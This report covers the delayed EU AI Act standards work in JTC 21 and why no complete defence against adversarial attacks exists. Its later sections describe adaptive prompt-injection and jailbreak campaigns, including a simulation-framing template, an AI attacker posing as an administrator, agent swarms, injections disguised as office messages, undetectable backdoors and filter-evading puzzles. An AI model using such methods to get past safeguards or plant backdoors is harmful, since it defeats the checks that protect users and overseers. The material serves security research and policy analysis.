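CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. The Commission requested the standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman (Anjinho, 2025), and wanted them in 2025. In April 2025, JTC 21 still expected its drafts to go out for public comment over the summer, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces with the committee. None of the drafts went out for comment that summer.

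| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests the standards |
| August 2024 | AI Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Commission reviews all the drafts and finds problems |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt measures to speed up the work; first enquiry opens, on quality management |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes postponing the high-risk duties |
| May 2026 | Enquiry on the cybersecurity draft opens |
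| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish the quality management standard; the postponement takes effect |
| October 2026 | Commission cites the quality management standard in the Official Journal |
| January 2027 | Planned publication of the cybersecurity standard |

The October 2025 measures came from the two organisations' technical boards, which supervise their committees. CEN-CENELEC describe the measures as exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft then passed its public enquiry, it could skip the formal vote that normally follows. The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

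The quality management standard, EN 18286, met that target. CEN-CENELEC approved it on 11 June 2026, almost six months before the due date, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. By coincidence, SC 27 published ISO/IEC 27090 on the same day. The other standards were further behind. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed the standards on cybersecurity, risk management, bias, datasets and conformity assessment as still in development. The planned date for the cybersecurity standard already falls after the boards' target.

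### The Digital Omnibus

The AI Act gave providers of high-risk systems until August 2026 to comply. With the standards late, the Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would apply only once standards and other support were available, according to the December issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The final amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

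Even the later dates may give companies too little time. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) estimates that companies need at least 12 months to implement the standards. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association, whose members would welcome more time, but the estimate seems plausible for a company that has to design and run its first attack tests. If prEN 18282 comes out on 12 January 2027, a maker of recruitment software will have less than 11 months before its duties start. The Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If it takes as long to cite prEN 18282, the company will have less than eight months after the citation.

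The European Commission could write common specifications to replace the late standards. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it said it had no plans to do so for now but might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### Many participants, few writers

Commission officials told JTC 21's plenary in November 2025 that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. About 200 people from 22 European countries had registered for that meeting, according to ETUC, so there were enough participants, but too few of them write the standards.

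*Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes an officer of one national AI committee on how few people do the work. National committees can have more than a hundred members on paper, but "in practice there are twenty people who keep track", and at most five write. This is one anonymous account, but it fits other evidence, such as JTC 21's appeal for more contributions to its draft on datasets and the October decision, which gave six late drafts to people who were already doing much of the work.

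Taking part in standards work requires time and money. Experts or their employers usually pay for travel. A newcomer from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to the documents took nine months. In slides for a January 2026 seminar, published by CEN-CENELEC (2026), the trade unions complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford to participate.

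The consensus rules make the shortage worse. National bodies and experts can submit as many comments as they like, and the writers have to deal with all of them. In late 2025 the editors of the risk management standard were working through more than 400 requests for reconsideration. A vote lasts 12 weeks regardless of how many comments it produces, but five writers would need far longer to answer 1,000 comments than 10. JTC 21 has since decided to set strict time limits for resolving comments.

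### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

CEN and CENELEC have agreed to prioritize international standards that meet European needs, so JTC 21 has to decide for each subject whether an ISO text is adequate. The hardest case was quality management, for which some members wanted to adopt ISO/IEC 42001. An expert who works in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that the push came from the United States and large technology companies.

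One objection to ISO/IEC 42001 was that it covers an organisation's processes, while the AI Act regulates products. The other was that ISO defines risk as risk to the organisation, not to people's health, safety and rights. Under that definition, a company could weigh harm to job applicants against its own profits. The European Commission eventually ruled that the standard did not meet the Act's requirements for quality management. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead, going through the ISO text line by line and keeping what it could.

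According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute delayed the start of this work by more than a year. Some of its interviewees suspected large companies of causing such delays deliberately, to keep the work at ISO, but offered no direct evidence. The dispute cannot explain why the other standards are late, because EN 18286 was the first to be finished. Without that delay, it would have taken about two years from the Commission's request, well within the normal range.

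Dividing the work between groups seems to have caused further trouble. When the Commission reviewed the drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems was how they fitted together. JTC 21 has a forum to find gaps, overlaps and inconsistencies between its five working groups. The cybersecurity draft depends on this coordination because its results feed into the provider's risk management, which another unfinished standard covers. There is much less reason to think that the split between SC 42 and SC 27 slowed ISO/IEC 27090, since SC 27 wrote it and needed only comments from SC 42.

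### Changes in the law and the technology

JTC 21 began drafting before the AI Act was final. The European Commission's 2023 request referred to the proposed law, and in 2025 the Commission replaced it with one based on the adopted text. Experts who had drafted requirements for the proposal had to check them against the new articles. This must have taken some time, but it hardly explains why some drafts were still unfinished two years after the Act entered into force.

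The technology also changed during the work. Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the finished standard covers prompt injection, which few security specialists had heard of at the start of that year. A committee that adds a new kind of attack during drafting has to research it, agree on the wording and take more comments.

A committee can also publish a standard first and amend it later. SC 42 published its AI vocabulary and its framework for machine learning in 2022 and approved amendments on generative AI in late 2025. In the meantime, readers had most of the material but not the part on generative AI.

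ETSI turned its specification on AI security into a European standard, EN 304 223, in about eight months, though it had the advantage of starting from the British code of practice. This suggests that standards for new technology do not have to take four years to draft. It also shows that a committee can write AI security requirements fairly quickly, provided that the requirements do not include pass marks for resistance to attack.

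### Unsettled science: guidance at ISO, redrafting in Europe

No one can yet write a general test that shows whether an AI system resists attack, and ISO's drafting rules exclude requirements that nobody can verify. This explains well why ISO/IEC 27090 recommends defences rather than requiring them, but it does little to explain why the work took four years. Recommending a measure whose effectiveness is uncertain is easier than requiring it, so choosing to write guidance probably saved SC 27 time.

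JTC 21 could not make the same choice, because only requirements can give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission also checks the drafts against a list of criteria, including that the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that tests should be reproducible and show objectively whether a system meets the law. When the Commission examined a working draft of the cybersecurity standard in 2025, it asked for a series of improvements, and the team began what ETUC describes as a "comprehensive redrafting exercise". The plan was to finish a new version by Christmas and deal with comments by the end of January 2026, but the enquiry opened in May.

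The same scientific problem may therefore have affected the two committees differently. SC 27 could write "should" and continue its work, while JTC 21 had to keep looking for verifiable wording that companies could follow.

Industry lobbying may also explain why some standards give guidance rather than set requirements. The expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that "requirements cost industry a lot of money" and that lobbying often kept ISO/IEC standards to recommendations. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, also said that many stakeholders prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. This could well have influenced some of SC 42's documents. But large companies promoted ISO/IEC 42001, which is full of requirements, so they evidently do not oppose all requirements. They may object mainly to requirements on the product. The lack of a reliable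 test is enough to explain why ISO/IEC 27090, which comes from SC 27, gives guidance, whatever the companies wanted.

### Does working faster weaken scrutiny?

Critics of the October 2025 decision can point out that national bodies may no longer get a formal vote on the final text, and that a small group does the drafting that a whole working group would otherwise do.

CEN-CENELEC reply that each working group still sees its draft for final comments, and that the public enquiry remains open to everyone. They also say they consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. These are reasonable safeguards. Losing the formal vote may matter fairly little, since national bodies can still reject a draft at the enquiry.

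A bigger problem is that if a draft skips the vote, comments from the enquiry have to wait for the next edition. Suppose a security researcher reads the cybersecurity draft and notices that its tests miss a common form of prompt injection. Even if the committee agreed, the first edition would still contain the gap. Such a gap matters in a standard on attacks, but it has to be weighed against having no standard, which leaves each provider to decide alone what to test.

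The Commission now reviews each requested standard before the enquiry, which should catch some problems earlier. But its officials mainly check whether a draft fits the law, and they may not notice if it fails to cover an attack.

### Who sits in JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people who work on JTC 21's standards and found 143.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
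|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Experts from companies and consultancies make up 55 percent of the list. Most of the company experts work for European firms, and nearly a quarter work for American ones, including four people each from Microsoft and IBM. The list is incomplete, since the Commission estimated that more than 200 experts take part. It may also overrepresent consultants, who have more reason than civil servants to mention a standards committee on LinkedIn.

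In January 2025 the European Commission accepted that industry provided most of the participants. By February 2026 it was citing a survey by JTC 21's inclusiveness group, which it said had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform that requires a login, so outsiders cannot check them.

The two findings may be compatible. A self-employed consultant could count as industry in the first and as independent in the second. If Corporate Europe Observatory had not counted the 24 consultants in its sample as industry, industry's share would have been 38 percent instead of 55. It matters whom the consultants work for, but they do not have to disclose their clients publicly.

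Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. Votes belong to national delegations, and a multinational with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One expert described people from seven countries who supported the same position and turned out to have the same line manager. Civil society is much weaker in the national committees that decide how to vote. Two of the 89 members of the British committee came from civil society. The European trade union, consumer, environmental and small business organisations can take part in JTC 21 but cannot vote, and the unions note in their CEN-CENELEC slides that they do not have an expert for each of the 34 national members.

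The Commission defends industry's central role on the grounds that companies have the technical knowledge needed for drafting and will be the main users of the standards. It also rejected conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone whose employer provides AI systems. The Commission's argument is fair for cybersecurity in particular, since the people who run large models see attacks that academics may never hear about. But the same people have an interest in acceptance criteria that their products already meet.

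Other interests do have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and consumer experts contributed to that standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The EU also funds the four organisations. Its annual grants, which cover all their standards work, range from €366,000 for the trade unions to €1.65 million for small businesses.

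### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September.

The Commission replied that it did not know the experts' employers, because the platform shows only which national body appointed each person. CEN and CENELEC do not allow working documents to circulate outside the bodies involved, and their code of conduct restricts participants from identifying one another. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argued that the ruling does not cover drafts and minutes, which have no legal effect, and that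 disclosing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In a letter of April 2026, the European Ombudsman noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

In her decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. Two days later she announced that she had asked the Commission to press for more openness. She suggested ways to do this, but her suggestions do not oblige CEN and CENELEC to publish anything.

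## Why is there no complete defence against adversarial attacks?

A complete defence would make an AI system behave acceptably on every input an attacker could choose, even if the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked. Nobody has one for a large AI model. Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that did well in their designers' tests, and mathematicians have proved that some kinds of defence cannot work in general. However, a successful attack on some systems now takes an expert hours instead of minutes.

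### What "complete" means

Other areas of computing have complete defences against particular attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, such as in the name field, and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from whatever was typed into the form. Applied correctly, they work every time. The software developer Willison (2025) argues that it is reasonable to want the same for prompt injection. He points out that if parameterised queries worked only 99 percent of the time, no online service that relied on them would be safe.

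A complete defence requires an AI model to respond acceptably to every version of any ordinary input that an attacker can produce. For image classifiers, researchers usually consider only versions in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small amount. Even this narrow set is far too large to search. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and if an attacker can raise, lower or keep each one, there are 3^150,528 possible pictures. Methods such as randomised smoothing can prove resistance to small changes of this kind, but an attacker can make other changes. For text, which an attacker can reword completely, nobody has a satisfactory definition of the set of versions a defence must cover.

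The condition that the attacker knows how the defence works comes from cryptography, where it dates from 1883. Attacks designed with this knowledge are called adaptive. A defence that works only while it is secret may fail as soon as an employee reveals it or an attacker guesses how it works.

### Why trained models can be fooled

Training reduces a model's errors on a collection of examples, which leaves attackers free to look for inputs unlike them.

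*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015) gives a simple account of why tiny changes can have large effects. Suppose a model scores a picture by multiplying each number in the picture by a weight and adding up the results. If an attacker changes every number by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights. With 150,528 numbers, weights with an average size of 0.01 and a change of 1/255 of the brightness range, the score rises by about 5.9. That could easily change the model's classification, although nobody looking at the picture would notice a difference. Real neural networks are more complicated, but many behave roughly this way for small changes to the input.

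Language models have the additional weakness that they receive instructions and other text through the same channel. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traces this to how the models work. A database engine handles commands and stored data differently, so developers can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. In his example of recruitment software, developers can mark the CV as data, or train the model to give priority to the recruiter's instructions, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology does not have.

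David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has been tricked into using its special privileges for someone who lacks them, much as a clerk with the key to a safe might obey a forged memo. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can only reduce the risk with a language model.

### Broken defences for image classifiers

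Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which shows how the model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless to an attacker, which made the model's errors harder to find but did not remove them. The researchers approximated the gradient instead, and defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

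Designers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but they often didn't try hard enough to break them. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry broke 13 more defences that had been tested this way in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). In the same year, Croce and Hein ran a standard set of attacks on more than 50 defended models. In all but one case, they measured lower accuracy under attack than the designers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points (Talluri, *AUTO-ART*, 2026).

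One approach, adversarial training, did survive in part. Developers generate attacks while training a model and teach the model to resist them. This gives real protection if the attacks keep adapting to the model during training, but only against the kind of attack used. Talluri describes a later study of 16 models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths, in which the models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could pick the most effective attack each time.

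### Twelve defences for language models

By 2025, many people designing defences for language models were again testing them against fixed lists of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 of these defences adaptively. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to break its developer's rules, for example to obtain instructions for making a weapon.

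Their automated attacks all worked in a loop. A program proposed wording, measured how close it came to succeeding, kept the best attempts and used them to write new ones. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. They allowed the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much computing power it would take.

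| Approach | Defence | Attack success with fixed attacks | Attack success with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasise the user's task in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Train the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Screen text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | – | Above 90% |
| Screen text with a separate detector | PIGuard | – | 71% |
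| Run the model again with a different task and compare | MELON | – | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The detectors failed because many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office messages, such as a note about a new company policy. A detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of innocent text. Hiding MELON's method from the attacker reduced the attacks' success rate by 19 percentage points, but most attacks still worked.

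The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so these figures cannot be used to rank them. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. Still, the results are strong evidence against relying on fixed attacks to test defences. Automated adaptive attacks have limits too. On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

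### Thousands of people against the newest models

Public competitions test commercial models with far more attackers than a research team has. In one, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to violate policies. Just over 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4 percent, succeeded. But when the organisers tried a selection of the attacks on various models, ten queries were enough to cause nearly every type of violation in most of the models.

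A later competition tested indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. Participants succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in line with attempts, so there was little sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

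Attacks that worked on the strongest model, Opus 4.5, were also the most likely to work on other models, where they succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time. Attacks on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One template, which presented the task as a simulation, needed only small changes to work in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Such attacks probably exploit something common to how companies train models to follow instructions.

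The participants had some advantages over real attackers, because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. However, they could not continue the attack over several turns. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of real-world security.

The figures also depend heavily on how success is counted. For Opus 4.5, 0.5 percent of attempts succeeded, but participants found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35 percent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from another test by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition. The success rate was 4.7 percent for a single strong attack, 33.6 percent for ten attempts and 63 percent for 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 percent chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed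 more than 99 percent of the time. The actual rate of 63 percent suggests that some targets are much harder to attack than others.

Gray Swan has since repeated its prompt injection competition several times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

### Better defences and better attackers in 2026

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model together with several defending models. The attacker earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods. The resulting attacker, also called GPT-Red, found more working attacks than human participants had in the scenarios from the late-2025 competition. It also posed as an administrator to get a real AI agent running a vending machine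 in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in scenarios not used in training, fewer than 4 percent of attempts succeeded, and the human attacks from the 2025 competition no longer worked. But on the hardest sets of attacks that OpenAI had held back, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50 percent to 89 percent. Wallace and colleagues conclude that robustness "remains far from solved".

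Anthropic's figures improved as well. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, and Claude Opus 5 then beat it. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, compared with 2.6 percent against Mythos 5 and 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8. No attack worked in 129 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a web browser with Anthropic's own software around it.

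A newer Google DeepMind study, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), gives a good reason not to treat such a zero as final. It used 16 AI agents in eight teams, which shared notes and copied each other's best attempts. Together they could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, was also the strongest attacker.

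| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted, 150 attempts, weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | Scenarios resisted, 150 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon attacking | Scenarios resisted, all attempts, Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 7% | 5% | 1% |

A tester using only the weaker attacker would have given Argon a perfect score over 150 attempts. That score fell to 92 percent when the same attacker could read Argon's reasoning.

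The test was harsher than real use in two ways. The researchers switched off the protections Google places around its models, and the attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as logging a blood pressure reading. A model might carry out such an action even if it would refuse to send someone's money to a stranger. In a separate test of Gemini 3.6 Flash with the outer protections on, a weaker attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios with up to 25 queries. The scenarios differ, so the two results do not show how much the protections helped.

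Newer models are not always more resistant to jailbreaks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares three models on the same harmful requests. Across two automated attack methods, the success rate was 2.7 percent on Fable 5, 5.8 percent on Opus 4.8 and 8.2 percent on Fable 5.1, the newest. The models' weaknesses hardly overlapped. Opus 4.8 was weaker on technical requests, such as ransomware, and Fable 5.1 was weaker on requests involving psychological manipulation.

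### What mathematicians have proved

Experiments show that particular defences failed, but a future one might still succeed. Mathematical results can rule out whole classes of defence only if their assumptions hold.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) considers a dishonest company that trains a model for a client. The company can build the model to check for a digital signature hidden in tiny details of the input. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. A tester who can only send inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the model misbehaves. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption most of the internet already relies on.

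A tester who could read the model's code might notice the signature check, so the researchers designed another backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who has the complete model and its training data. This backdoor is for one simple training method, based on random features, and the company plants it by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. The proof that it stays hidden assumes that a particular mathematical problem, related to those behind some modern encryption, is too hard to solve in practice.

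These results rule out a general, efficient test for showing that a finished model has no backdoor. They also mean that a model that seems to resist small changes to its inputs may be indistinguishable from one that its maker can fool on any input. They do not show that honestly trained models must be vulnerable. A client could still supervise the training, or try to neutralise a backdoor without finding it.

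Many companies block harmful requests by putting a small filter that needs little computing power in front of a large model. Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), proved that for some models no such filter can work. An attacker can hide the request inside a puzzle that takes a known amount of computation to solve. The large model has time to solve it, but the filter does not and cannot distinguish it from a harmless puzzle. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist and that the filter has much less computing power than the model. It does not rule out filters as powerful as the model or protections built into the model itself, and it does not estimate how often a filter would fail against the attackers a company faces.

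Filters also have a limit that does not depend on cryptography. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of an agent that lists the files in a folder, encrypts them and deletes the originals. Each step is routine administration, but together they amount to a ransomware attack. A filter that checks each step separately has no basis for blocking any of them, but one that checks the whole sequence might have one.

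**Accuracy and robustness.** Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), constructed a task in which the two conflict. A classifier has to choose between two labels using one strong clue, which is right with probability p, and a great many faint clues, each barely better than chance. Combining the faint clues gives almost perfect accuracy. But an attacker who can shift every clue slightly can make the faint ones point the other way. The researchers proved that if a classifier's ordinary error rate is δ, its accuracy under this attack is at most

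δ × p / (1 − p).

If the strong clue is right 95 percent of the time, a classifier that is right 99 percent of the time on ordinary inputs can be right at most 19 percent of the time under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95 percent of the time with or without the attack.

The theorem applies to this constructed task, and real tasks may be easier. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that in common image collections, pictures of different things differ by more than the small changes attackers usually make. A classifier that is accurate and robust to such changes should therefore exist, though current training methods do not find one.

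None of these proofs shows that every AI system must be insecure. For prompt injection, the case against a complete defence rests mainly on how language models work and on the record of broken defences.

### Will prompt injection ever be solved?

In December 2025 David C wrote on the NCSC's website that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. He advised organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, chiefly by limiting what a system can do if an attack succeeds. He added that if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for the job. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged that month that the problem might never be fully solved.

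His argument is persuasive that there can be no guarantee a model will resist attacks, but less persuasive about how often attacks will succeed. A model that only predicts the next token can still learn to ignore instructions in a CV almost every time, and the results for GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 suggest that models are learning this. But the developer has no reason to be sure that a model will ignore them every time. The argument would not apply to a different kind of model that processed instructions and data separately.

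Progress in 2026 has led to more optimistic headlines, but researchers at the companies remain cautious. The Decoder's suggestion that Opus 5 may have solved the problem applies only to browser use. In November, Kurakin and colleagues still judged prompt injection "quite far from solved", even though scores on several benchmarks had become nearly perfect.

### Attacks that take longer

Even an incomplete defence can make attacks harder. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, compares two systems released six months apart. Its experts looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning one that works for many different harmful requests. They needed 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long.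 AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. It attributes the improvement to extra layers of protection, such as separate programs that monitor conversations, and to companies' efforts to find and repair weaknesses quickly.

The institute nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the improvement was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse took about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The time needed to jailbreak different companies' latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Models with open weights, which anyone can download and alter, have improved much less because an attacker can remove the protections.

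More capable models are not necessarily harder to attack. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, meaning the score explains about a tenth of the variation in resistance). The amount of work a company puts into its defences seems to matter more, which is encouraging because any company can decide to do that work.

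Hours of expert time may become a less useful measure of how hard an attack is to find as AI takes over the search. An attacker with access to something like GPT-Red needs computing power more than expert time. The figures also measure how long the first person took to find an attack. The 10-minute jailbreak used a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour one required a new method. If its discoverer had posted the method online, the next attacker could have used it in minutes, until the company fixed the weakness.

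## What can be proved or measured about resistance to attack?

Nobody can show that a large AI model resists every attack, but researchers can establish narrower claims. A verification program can prove that a small network gives the same answer for every slightly altered version of an image, and a tester can measure how often a particular attack works. Developers can also add random noise to inputs so that the answer stays the same for any change to the input below a known size, or design the surrounding software so that a successful attack on the model can do little harm.

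### Formal proof

Part 2 of the 24029 series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), explains how to use formal proof. The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. Take an image x₀ that a network classifies correctly. The network is locally robust at x₀ if it gives the same answer for every input x within a distance ε:

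‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

The distance can be measured in several ways, but ε is most often the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. With ε = 2/255, an attacker can shift every value by up to two of the 255 brightness steps.

A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, cannot try all these inputs one by one, so it calculates limits on what the network could output. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, can each take any value from −1 to 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. The simplest method finds a range for each number separately. It gives a range of −2 to 2 for both y₁ and y₂, and therefore −4 to 4 for z. But the x₂ terms cancel, so z equals 2x₁ and always lies between −2 and 2. A method that keeps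 track of the original inputs finds this narrower range.

Suppose the network's answer changes only if z exceeds 3. The better method proves that z never exceeds 3. The simple method returns "unknown", although no attack exists. Neither method would report a false proof unless the program has a bug. ISO/IEC 24029-2 therefore recognises three outcomes: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

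Real networks contain units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. If a verifier cannot determine whether a unit's input is positive or negative, it can split the problem into two cases and bound each separately. Enough splitting always produces a definite answer, but every split can double the work, and a network may have many thousands of units. The problem is NP-complete, so researchers don't expect to find a method that is fast for every network. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that researchers must either restrict the kinds of model they use or accept that some cases will get no answer.

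### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Verifiers compete every year at VNN-COMP. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the specified property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

These figures make the technology look somewhat better than it is, because participants propose many of the problems themselves and most of the networks are small. One problem set uses two vision transformers, from the same family of networks as language models. They have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), and their designers simplified them to make verification easier. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million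 parameters, while language models have billions.

*Veriphi* (2026) describes a proof attempt at a similar scale, on a model with 105.8 million parameters that plans the transport of aircraft parts for Airbus. The verifier proved 4 of 10 sampled problems robust to 5 percent changes, in an average of 2.6 seconds. Ten problems are too few to estimate the overall share precisely, and the changes represent flight delays and shifts in demand rather than deliberate attacks.

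Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 outputs take up about 4 GB, before the verifier stores its own calculations. They nearly halved peak memory by dividing the work between two graphics processors, but the bounds for deeper networks became much looser. Another way of dividing the work saved 34 to 39 percent of the memory and left the bounds unchanged.

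Such results are usually summarized as certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier also proves local robustness. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks whose developers trained them specifically so that their robustness could be proved. CIFAR-10 contains tiny images in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains slightly larger ones in 200.

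| Images | ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer within 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

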